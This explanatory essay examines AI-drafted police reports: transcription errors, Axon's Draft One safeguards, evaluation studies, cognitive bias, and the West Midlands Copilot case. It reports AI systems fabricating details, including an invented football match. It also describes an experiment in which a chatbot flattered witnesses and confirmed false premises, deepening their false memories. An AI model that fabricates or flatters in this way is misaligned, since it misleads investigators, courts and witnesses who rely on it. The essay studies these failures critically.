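When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and a speech recogniser transcribes it. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them Axon engineers, list the problems at this stage in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*. Vehicles and police radios drown out speech, and when several people talk at once, the transcript may attribute one person's words to another. This can make a bystander's accusation read as a suspect's confession. The officer who was there may notice the error, most reliably by replaying the audio.

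Some speech recognisers also invent whole sentences. They choose words that fit both the sound and the text so far, and when the sound is faint or contains no speech, they can rely mostly on the text and produce a fluent remark that nobody made. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report how often this happens on body-camera audio. Their system can work with several recognisers, so a figure for one would not necessarily apply to the others.

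The usual measure of transcription quality would barely register such a sentence. It is the *word error rate*,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted, and *N* is the number of words people actually spoke. In a 4,000-word interview, an invented sentence of twelve words adds 0.3 percentage points, the same as writing "a" for "the" twelve times. Testers therefore have to count invented sentences separately. They should also include long stretches of traffic noise and silence, where any words in the transcript are fabricated.

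Some tools change speech by design. According to Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, English witness statements should reproduce an offender's swear words, but most transcription tools automatically remove them. Their study covers ADA, a program that Hertfordshire police tested for drafting the statements of domestic abuse victims.

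A recogniser can also correctly transcribe speech unrelated to the incident. In Heber City, Utah, a film was playing near an officer's body camera, and the AI-written report said that the officer had turned into a frog. Accounts differ on which product wrote the report and which film was playing. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, citing the television station FOX 13, identifies the film as *The Princess and the Frog* but does not name the product. Nobody was likely to believe that report, but a crime drama could have caused a more believable error, such as a false mention of a gun.

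### From the transcript to a narrative

The language model that writes the draft works from more than the transcript. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams points out that the model also follows vendor instructions that neither the officer nor the department can see. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the program suggests details to add, based on the transcript, and the officer can type or dictate notes for the software to work into the draft. In Axon's own records system, the draft also includes whatever the officer has entered in the report's other fields. These additions fill gaps, but a mistyped field can end up in the narrative.

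The model can misread an accurate transcript. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation only to show that they are listening. A draft might present this as agreement, or even as a confession. In a September 2024 memo, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, described a worse error. Criminal Legal News reports that Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene where that officer had not been. The prosecutors' office stopped accepting narratives produced with AI. Asking the officer would easily disprove such an entry, but a reader of the report has no particular reason to ask.

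Axon guards against invented details mainly by having the model leave blanks. If the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the draft should contain a bracketed INSERT statement for the officer to complete. In the earlier traffic stop example, the draft would have a blank for the car's colour and would not mention a silver Honda. The design is sensible, but Kulkarni and colleagues do not say how often the model leaves a blank when it should and how often it guesses.

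A report drafted from a transcript will omit anything nobody said aloud unless the officer adds it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told Just Science that nonverbal signs, such as sweating and looking around, often matter more than what people say, especially when they are lying. Axon advises officers to narrate their observations during the call, which gets more of the scene into the transcript. But a guess spoken under stress ("he's got something in his hand") then also becomes source material for the report.

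### The officer's edits and signature

The officer is best placed to check the draft, because they saw the incident and can usually replay the recording. But when a department creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, the default settings let people in that role read transcripts and generate drafts, but not play recordings. Unless an administrator changes the setting, they can check the draft only against a transcript that may contain the same error.

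Draft One has several features meant to make officers read its drafts. Officers must deal with every INSERT statement before submitting, and type their name under an acknowledgement. A department can also have the software plant absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer deletes them. The department can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. These measures probably stop some officers from submitting drafts unread. But an officer can spot a planted sentence at a glance and still miss a wrong street name, and moving words around counts towards the required changes. An officer can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before signing anything. EFF found that a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

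The standard acknowledgement says that the report accurately represents the officer's recollection. An Oklahoma City sergeant who tried the software told the Associated Press that a draft was "100% accurate", in a story carried by Fortune (2024). The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing. If the colour was on the recording, the draft was more complete than the sergeant's memory, which is an advantage. But the sergeant could not have confirmed the colour from memory, and would have had to replay the audio to know whether it came from the recording or was fabricated.

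Adams argues that people remember a report better if they wrote it than if they reviewed it. A false detail in the draft may also alter what the officer remembers. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in an experiment with 432 people, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

In Hertfordshire, the witness approves the final statement along with the officer, and so has a chance to object. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird still found small errors and omissions in the statements, including some hallucinations, as well as vocabulary that witnesses do not normally use. Inexperienced writers benefited from the software, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it. The evaluation covered only the first version of the software, and a revised version was ready for trial by the time the evaluation was published.

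Careful review also takes up some of the time that vendors promise to save. In Hertfordshire, extra quality checks cancelled some of the gains. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Draft One by Adams and others, found no time savings, yet about half of the same officers later told the researchers that it had saved them time. Kulkarni and colleagues put the saving at 22 minutes per report, but they relied on users' own estimates. If officers can misjudge how long a report took, their impression that the drafts are accurate deserves little weight unless the drafts are checked.

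Some officers use general chatbots instead of these products. Fortune (2025) reported that immigration agents had used ChatGPT for reports, in one case generating a narrative from photographs. A general chatbot has no INSERT rule or acknowledgement unless somebody adds one.

### Prosecutors and judges

A signed police report often becomes the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how the report influences a case. Prosecutors use it when deciding whether to charge, and judges when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. It also shapes plea bargains, sentencing and arguments over whether a search was lawful. Ferguson expects the greatest effect in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation and seldom a grand jury. In those cases, there may be nobody with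 both the time and the material to check a false statement.

Ferguson is also concerned that a model can fill legal gaps in an officer's account as well as factual ones. Standards such as reasonable suspicion and probable cause depend on that account. If an officer stopped a man on a vague hunch, and the draft adds "he matched the description of the suspect" because reports of stops often say so, the draft has supplied a legal justification the officer may not have had. A judge deciding whether the stated facts justify the stop will not discover that one of them came from the software.

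Human-written reports are a flawed baseline, though. A Jotwell review of Ferguson's article observes that many already consist of boilerplate reused with new names and dates. An officer can paste in "he matched the description" without AI, but Ferguson stresses that the officer who does so is the author and has to answer for it.

Defendants know when a report about them is wrong, but they need evidence to prove it. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, lists what someone needs to contest a generated claim: knowledge that software produced it, the footage it relies on, the model version, the output log and the error rates for the relevant conditions. Police hold the footage and the logs, and the defence sees them only through disclosure. Linking each claim to a moment in the video makes it easier to check, but according to the paper, the link can also make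 a wrong claim look as if someone has already checked it.

### Ninety-two supervisors

A supervisor normally approves a report before it leaves the department. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced supervisors see any difference in quality between reports written with and without AI. They took 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, 20 of these were drafted with Draft One. The 92 reviewers held the rank of sergeant or above and had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. They produced 354 evaluations without knowing which reports had involved AI, in an experiment the researchers call triple-blind.

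The reviewers found no difference in overall quality between the AI-assisted reports and the others, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038). Adams estimates that the accuracy ratings fell from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile. The reviewers would have approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group, and they did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones.

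The *p*-value means that if AI made no difference to the ratings, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time. But the researchers compared six dimensions of quality. With six independent comparisons and no real difference, the chance that at least one reaches this level is

1 − (1 − 0.038)^6 ≈ 21 percent.

That weakens the finding, unless the researchers had singled out accuracy in advance. They also note that the AI reports scored lower on all six dimensions. By chance, all six differences would fall in the same direction only 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1 percent, of the time. That calculation treats the dimensions as independent too, but a reviewer who finds a report inaccurate will probably also find it less useful. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few poor ones could account for much of the gap.

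A larger problem is that the reviewers judged how accurate the reports seemed, without comparing them with the recordings. A supervisor can notice a contradiction or a missing step, but "a silver Honda" looks as accurate as "a car", and perhaps more so, whether or not the detail is correct. The true difference in accuracy could be larger than the difference in ratings, absent, or reversed. Style could also explain the ratings, since the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, although the ratings did not follow measured readability.

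In the experiment, reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works from a transcript, but approved them as often as the others. A department cannot rely on its sergeants to recognise AI drafts by reading them, so it has to label those reports if it wants them to get extra scrutiny.

Axon's engineers ran their own blind comparison, with 24 experts and 113 pairs of reports. Reports written with the software scored better on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Accuracy was not one of the categories, and neither experiment measured how often the reports were wrong.

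### The missing draft

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. An officer who used another company's records system edited the draft in a browser and copied it into that system, and the original was lost when the officer closed the tab. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which sentences came from the software. Some departments could not list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said theirs were not searchable. The Palm Beach County sheriff required a disclosure in each report, so a keyword search found more than 3,000.

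At an earlier public roundtable, Axon's product manager said the company had deliberately chosen not to store the draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author throughout, while here a company's software writes the first version and an officer revises it. EFF's argument is stronger because the software's errors may recur across hundreds of departments, while an officer's discarded wording is little help in judging anyone else's reports.

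Some arithmetic shows what disappears with the draft. Let *D* be the number of false details in a batch of drafts, *c* the share that officers remove, and *O* the number that officers add themselves. The finished reports then contain

*F* = *D*(1 − *c*) + *O*

false details. Suppose an auditor compares 100 finished reports with the recordings and finds eight. The software may have made eight errors, with the officers catching none. It may have made 80, with the officers catching 90 percent. Or the officers may have introduced all eight. The auditor has learned the error rate of the finished reports, which is worth knowing, but cannot work out the software's error rate or how well officers correct it. The department therefore can't tell whether to replace the software or retrain the officers.

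Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, which its May 2026 guide dates to December 2025. Axon says the option supports new legislation such as California's, which requires departments to preserve original drafts, according to Police1. The option is off by default and saves only the version from before the officer began editing. An auditor with that version, the finished report and the recording can calculate *D*, *c* and *O*.

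The software does not store the notes an officer types or dictates before drafting. It logs only that the officer provided some. If a retained draft mentions a silver Honda and the recording doesn't, the detail may have come from the officer's notes or from a model error. Auditors can avoid this problem by counting only drafts made without notes, but those drafts may come from simpler incidents.

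Axon can learn something from edits that departments could not. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025), dated a month before EFF's findings, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the changes, after removing personal details. This need not contradict the product manager's account, since the comparison could happen before the draft disappears. But without the recording, edits are a poor measure of accuracy. If an officer corrects one error, the edit doesn't show whether the draft contained one error or ten. Many edits also add details the microphone could not pick up, rather than correct errors.

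### A study that would be enough

*AI Generated Police Reports* (June 2025), a Fair and Just Prosecution brief for American district attorneys, warned that no independent evaluation supported Axon's claim that its report-writing software had been rigorously tested. An adequate evaluation would need recorded incidents, facts established independently of any report, and a comparison between officers who use the software and officers who don't.

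Testers could combine staged incidents with a random sample of real recordings, as in the test of interview summaries described earlier. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), British guidance on testing language models in policing, also recommends representative data and operational scenarios. In the staged incidents, the script and extra cameras would also establish facts that nobody says aloud, such as which hand held the knife.

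After a staged incident, the testers would randomly assign officers to write their reports unaided or with the software. A third group could write an outline first and have the software turn it into prose, which Adams thinks would preserve more of the officer's own thinking. The testers would keep the transcript, the officer's notes, the original draft and the signed report. In the staged cases, they could also insert plausible false details into some drafts and count how many the officers remove. Some of this testing should happen months after the software is introduced, because Quinn expects officers to check less as they get used to it.

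Scorers who do not know how a report was written would then mark it claim by claim. The main result should be the share of signed reports with at least one *material* error or omission, one that could change a decision to arrest, search, charge or detain someone. Lawyers for both sides could agree on the definition in advance. A misspelt street name might not count, but a missing "not" in a suspect's statement would.

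The scorers need checking too. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, the physician who first checked the errors had also designed the test and written the marking rules, so the researchers gave a second clinician items that nobody had yet judged. A police study could do the same with a reviewer from outside the project.

Testers should also look for omissions that would suit the vendor. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) points out that Axon sells Tasers, drones and licence plate readers, all of which can feature in the reports its software drafts. A licence-plate company once advised police to leave its product out of reports if they could. Stanley doubts that any vendor has trained its software to do this, but testers can easily check by staging incidents that involve the vendor's equipment and seeing whether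 the drafts mention it.

Such a study has to be fairly large. Suppose 10 percent of unaided reports and 15 percent of AI-assisted ones contain a material error. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

reports, or more if the same few officers write many of them. Having officers in both groups report on the same incidents could reduce the number. At half an hour of scoring per report, two groups of 680 would take one person 680 hours, which is expensive for a single department but not for a company or a government whose tool many departments use.

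## How a false detail takes hold in an investigation

An officer signs an AI-drafted report that mentions a silver Honda, although nobody on the recording described the car. The next morning a detective reads the report and starts looking for one. Several well-studied habits of thought make it likely that the detective will find something and colleagues will believe it.

### Building on a false start

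*Anchoring* is the influence of an early piece of information on later judgments, even after people doubt it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants rolled the dice, treated the total as the prosecutor's demand in months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 3 chose 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 chose 7.8 months, although they had rolled the dice themselves.

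Correcting a false detail doesn't fully remove its influence. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Psychologists treat this as a separate effect from anchoring on a number, but a detective who learns on Thursday that the Honda was a software error faces a similar practical problem.

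*Confirmation bias* means seeking or interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes. Suppose a traffic camera near the crime scene recorded 2,000 cars in the relevant hour, and one local car in 200 is a silver Honda. A search for silver Hondas will find about ten, even if the culprit drove a blue Ford. If one of the ten belongs to someone with a burglary conviction, the invented detail has produced a suspect. The detective may then interpret a vague witness statement or a grey shape on another camera as further support.

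People are also prone to *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid caught 97 percent of the events they were supposed to respond to. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though it was contradicted by other gauges that they knew were accurate.

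A false detail can also take hold in identification work. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers assigned the program's confidence scores at random, yet participants tended to think the candidate with the highest score looked most like the perpetrator.

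Forgetting that a claim came from software can make matters worse, even though it should weaken automation bias. Suppose an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into a briefing note. A colleague cites the note in an email, and a manager who reads the email writes that "intelligence indicates" a silver Honda. Each of them has described their source fairly enough, but the manager's readers can't tell that the claim came from a chatbot, so they have no reason to give it the extra check they might give a chatbot's answer. Words like "possibly" also tend to disappear when people shorten a text.

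Copies can then look like corroboration. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the culprit drove a silver Honda, which is odds of 1 to 4. A witness report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by 3. Three independent reports of that quality multiply them by 27:

1/4 × 3³ = 6.75,

or a probability of 87 percent. If two of the reports merely repeat the other, the odds rise only to 3/4, or 43 percent. If all three repeat something a language model made up, they should stay at 1 to 4. The detective has three documents in the file in each case.

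Witnesses who did see the event can lose their independence too. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes experiments in which eyewitnesses learned that a suspect had confessed. Many changed their lineup choice to match the confession, and in another experiment people withdrew their support for an innocent suspect's alibi. An investigator who mentions the silver Honda during interviews may therefore hear sincere statements that support it.

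### Why specific claims persuade

"A man left in a silver Honda" cannot be more probable than "a man left in a car", because every silver Honda is a car. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Extra detail can make a claim seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that must be true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes how Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion made a better story by supplying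 a reason for the suspension.

Details also affect how much people trust the speaker. Bell and Loftus (1989), in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, had mock jurors read about a robbery and murder. Some read testimony that named the items a customer had bought, while others read only that the customer had bought a few things. The shopping had no bearing on guilt, but jurors were more likely to favour the prosecution when its witness named the items. They seem to have inferred that the witness had a good memory.

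It is often reasonable to trust a person's account more when it is specific. Someone who was in a shop can name the items there more easily than someone who wasn't, and a liar who adds details risks contradiction. But a language model can add "silver Honda" as easily as "car", so a specific detail in its output is poor evidence that the input supported it.

Detail does not always make information more persuasive, though. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed experiments and found that vivid information often persuaded people no more than dull information did. There is better evidence that details persuade when they seem to show how much a source knows, and police reports are full of such details.

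### Fingerprint examiners and their own past decisions

Expertise gives only limited protection against false details. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in ordinary casework about five years earlier. A colleague then showed the examiner the same pair, but said it was the one the FBI had wrongly declared a match in the Madrid bombing investigation. The colleague asked the examiner to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

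Only one of the five declared a match again. Three now said different people had made the prints, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The study has weaknesses. It had only five participants, who each judged one pair, and no comparison group that saw the pairs again under neutral conditions. The false background was also extreme, since few examiners hear from a colleague that a match is a famous mistake. It pushed participants towards clearing a suspect, whereas the greater worry in casework is that examiners will be pushed towards a false match.

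Examiners also change their minds without misleading context. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, the FBI retest, examiners repeated about 89 percent of their identifications after seven months. If each of Dror's five examiners had an 11 percent chance of changing an identification anyway, the chance that at least four would do so is roughly 1 in 1,500. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain Dror's result, unless the prints in his study were much harder to judge than the FBI's.

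A second experiment is weaker evidence than people usually suggest. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs of fingerprints each from their own past cases. In half of the 48 trials, the examiners were told that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. They changed 4 of those 24 decisions, the 17 percent that later papers quote, but they also changed 2 of the 24 decisions made without such information. If the information had no effect, at least four of the six changes would still fall in the trials that included it about a third of the time. Hall and Player (2008) tested 70 examiners and found that an emotional case description did not measurably change their conclusions.

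The broader evidence comes from many fields. DNA analysts, for instance, formed different opinions of the same mixture when they knew a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. The effect is real, but neither 17 percent nor four in five is a reliable estimate of how often context changes decisions in casework.

Some examiners argue that context makes them more accurate, since a match is more likely when the suspect has confessed. Thompson examines this argument in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* with a model in which an examiner declares a match when the similarity of two prints passes a threshold. Every threshold produces errors because some pairs from different people look more alike than some pairs from the same person.

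In an invented example, similarity scores average 0 for different-source pairs and 3 for same-source pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a threshold of 2.5, the examiner finds 69 percent of true matches and falsely matches 0.6 percent of different-source pairs. If the examiner lowers the threshold to 2.0 after hearing of a confession, they find 84 percent of true matches, about a fifth more, but falsely match 2.3 percent of different-source pairs, nearly four times as many. A declared match is then 37 times as likely for a same-source pair as for a different-source pair, down from 111 times.

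The jury doesn't know that the confession lowered the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. It hears about the confession from a detective and about the match from the examiner, so it counts the confession twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of this research, concludes from Thompson's analysis that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. An invented detail in a case file could have the same effect as the confession.

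### Brandon Mayfield

The mistake that Dror's team used to mislead examiners began with the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. A computer search returned 20 candidates, among them Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One FBI examiner declared a match, two others agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, an independent examiner the court appointed for the defence also declared a match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

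The Justice Department's inspector general explained the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two fingerprints were unusually similar, as one would expect after searching tens of millions of people's prints for the closest match. After finding about ten points that seemed to correspond, the examiners began to reason backwards, interpreting murky marks in the smudged print as features because Mayfield's clear print had features there. They also relied on tiny details that the image was too poor to support, and explained away a large area that didn't fit by supposing that it came from a separate touch.

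Confirmation bias affected how FBI examiners read a smudged fingerprint. Extra examiners didn't correct for it, because the verifiers knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The agreement of three examiners was therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would have been.

On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, Spanish police also warned the FBI that their own comparison was negative. FBI examiners defended their conclusion instead of reopening it. In an affidavit, the FBI then told an American judge that the Spanish were believed to have felt satisfied with the identification after a meeting in Madrid. Spanish officials later disputed that account. A judge reading the affidavit would have thought the two police forces agreed when they did not.

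Mayfield was a convert to Islam and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The inspector general found that the examiners did not know of his religion when they first declared a match, but that what they learned about him later probably made them slower to reconsider. Investigators had found this information because the false match led them to look into his life.

### Witnesses can absorb false details too

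Unlike a recording, a witness's memory may change when an investigator gets something wrong. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent surveillance video of an armed robbery at a shop. Some then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false premise. One of these was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

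The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot that only read out a script, or a generative chatbot that also commented on each answer. If a participant accepted the detail about the car, the generative chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. A control group was not asked these questions. All participants took a memory test afterward and another a week later. The table gives the share of the five misleading items that people misremembered.

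| Questioning after the video | False memories immediately | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted and generative chatbots asked the same questions, so the gap of about ten points between them is probably due to the comments. People who talked to the generative chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. The chatbot's effect lasted a week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the gap between the two groups shrank from 26 points to 16 as the control group made more errors.

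The researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed the chatbot to agree with whatever people answered. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by a leading, flattering interviewer. It doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would invent a detail such as a car, and it didn't include a human interviewer for comparison.

Altered pictures have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people viewed 24 images. After an unrelated task, they saw either the same images again or versions that AI had edited or animated. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects and surroundings, for example by increasing the number of soldiers in a scene. Participants then answered questions about the *original* images. The control group, who had seen the originals twice, averaged 2.3 false memories out of a possible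 12, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen edited images and 4.6 for those who had seen videos made from edited images. The last group was also 1.19 times as confident in its false memories as the control group.

Again, the changes were deliberate, and many were larger than the errors a sharpening tool is likely to make. Remembering a briefly seen photograph also differs from remembering an assault. Still, a witness who studies an "enhanced" picture of a suspect may later describe the invented face from what feels like memory, and detectives would then have a second source for it. Spearing and colleagues have since run a more direct test using AI-written police reports.

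### West Midlands Police and the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England had to plan for a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Decisions about away fans depended on a safety advisory group, a panel convened by the city council. The force at first expected Maccabi's fans to attend. It had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 had also led to serious disorder, and the force's assessment of those events tipped it towards recommending a ban on away fans.

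Two official accounts explain what happened next. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a letter of 14 January to the home secretary from Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. It gives preliminary findings based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a February report by members of Parliament.

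On 1 October 2025, an officer discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The force's briefing to the safety group on 7 October was mostly accurate. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. On 10 October the force's gold commander, the officer in overall charge, replied with a letter that contained false and unbalanced statements about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

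The group met again on 16 October. Officers gave another oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors. The group then decided to exclude Maccabi's fans, advising Aston Villa to give them no tickets.

The ban caused an outcry, and the prime minister called it wrong. The group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report of the information behind their assessment. The report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, the detail that later made the case famous. That match never took place; West Ham played at home that evening against the Greek club Olympiacos. The ban stayed in place, and the Birmingham match went ahead on 6 November without away fans.

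Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. Six of them appear below.

| Claim in the written report | What Cooke found | Published explanation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool |
| 5,000 officers deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | They had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris; the chief constable called the figure a "professional assumption" |
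| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group | None for this claim |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | None for this claim |
| They tore down Palestinian flags, as a group of 500 to 600 | Three recorded incidents involving flags | None for this claim |
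| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | None for this claim |

Nearly all the errors about Amsterdam made the disorder seem worse or the fans more to blame. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both what the force told the group and how strongly it argued. The force had heard from many people who opposed the match, but it consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban. The Dutch police were the only foreign force it spoke to, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

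Some of the report's contents also bypassed a safeguard, the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Checking a fixture list would have quickly exposed the West Ham error.

At first, the officers who used Copilot did not tell the force's leaders where that claim had come from, according to evidence the Committee saw. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the Committee on 1 December that the claim came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match with a Google search. He corrected this in a letter to the Committee on 12 January, saying the claim had come from Copilot. The Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but found that others in the force had already disclosed the use of AI by his second appearance.

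Meanwhile, the claims about Amsterdam spread. Senior officers quoted them to the safety group and to Parliament, and one officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the written report. Someone who followed the story could have met the same claims in an official report, a press interview and parliamentary evidence without realising that they all came from the same source.

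### How much of this was the AI's fault?

The invented West Ham match is the clearest case of a false detail. Guildford attributed it to Copilot, and a member of the force told inspectors it was "an AI hallucination". But the match cannot have persuaded the safety group to exclude the fans on 16 October, because it first reached the group in the report for the 24 October meeting. News stories that present the ban as a result of the match get the order wrong.

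The Amsterdam claims matter more because, through them, AI may have contributed to the original decision. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims originated in a Copilot query, and it traced some of the 10 October letter to an AI search. AI-derived material was therefore in the force's case six days before the exclusion. The oral briefing on 16 October left the errors out, but Cooke thought they would still have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

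It is much harder to say how much Copilot contributed to the false claims about Amsterdam. Neither account specifies which claims came from Copilot, what the user asked, or what Copilot answered. Copilot searches the web, so it may have repeated a false claim rather than invented one. The user may also have assumed in the question that the fans were violent. And people clearly made some errors without Copilot, such as attributing a deployment of 5,000 officers in Paris to Amsterdam.

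The force might also have recommended a ban without the false claims. It still had the threats from local people, the prospect of large protests, and the Dutch commanders' remark that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed that remark, but said it reflected the conduct of both sides. The evidence does support the conclusion that the force was already inclined to see the fans as dangerous and accepted, without checking, false claims from software and its own officers that fitted this view.

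The case is still under investigation. On 26 August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and that it was investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. These allegations are unproven and may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC also says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, but the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban in place.

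The inspectorate published its final report in early September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report again traces the West Ham claim to Copilot and recommends quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

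## Procedures that limit the influence of false detail

A ban like the one in the West Midlands prevents AI errors but also gives up whatever the software does well. Police forces that keep using the tools need to stop false details from influencing staff before anyone finds them. Telling staff to be careful won't achieve that. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower does not remove cognitive bias and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to control what people see and when they see it.

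### Sequential unmasking in the laboratory

In *sequential unmasking*, examiners record their reading of the evidence before seeing information that could bias it. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed it in *Sequential Unmasking* for DNA samples that are faint or contain several people's DNA. Analysts describe a sample by its alleles, the genetic variants at particular places in the genome. Suppose one place shows a clear allele 12 and a faint signal at 15. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 12 and 15 may count the faint signal as real. If the suspect has 12 and 17, the same analyst may dismiss it as noise and assume that 17 was too faint to detect.

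The procedure has five steps:

1. A case manager who knows the file decides what to test and how, and gives the analyst only the evidence samples.
2. The analyst lists the alleles in each sample, estimates how many people contributed and how likely it is that some alleles failed to show, and writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
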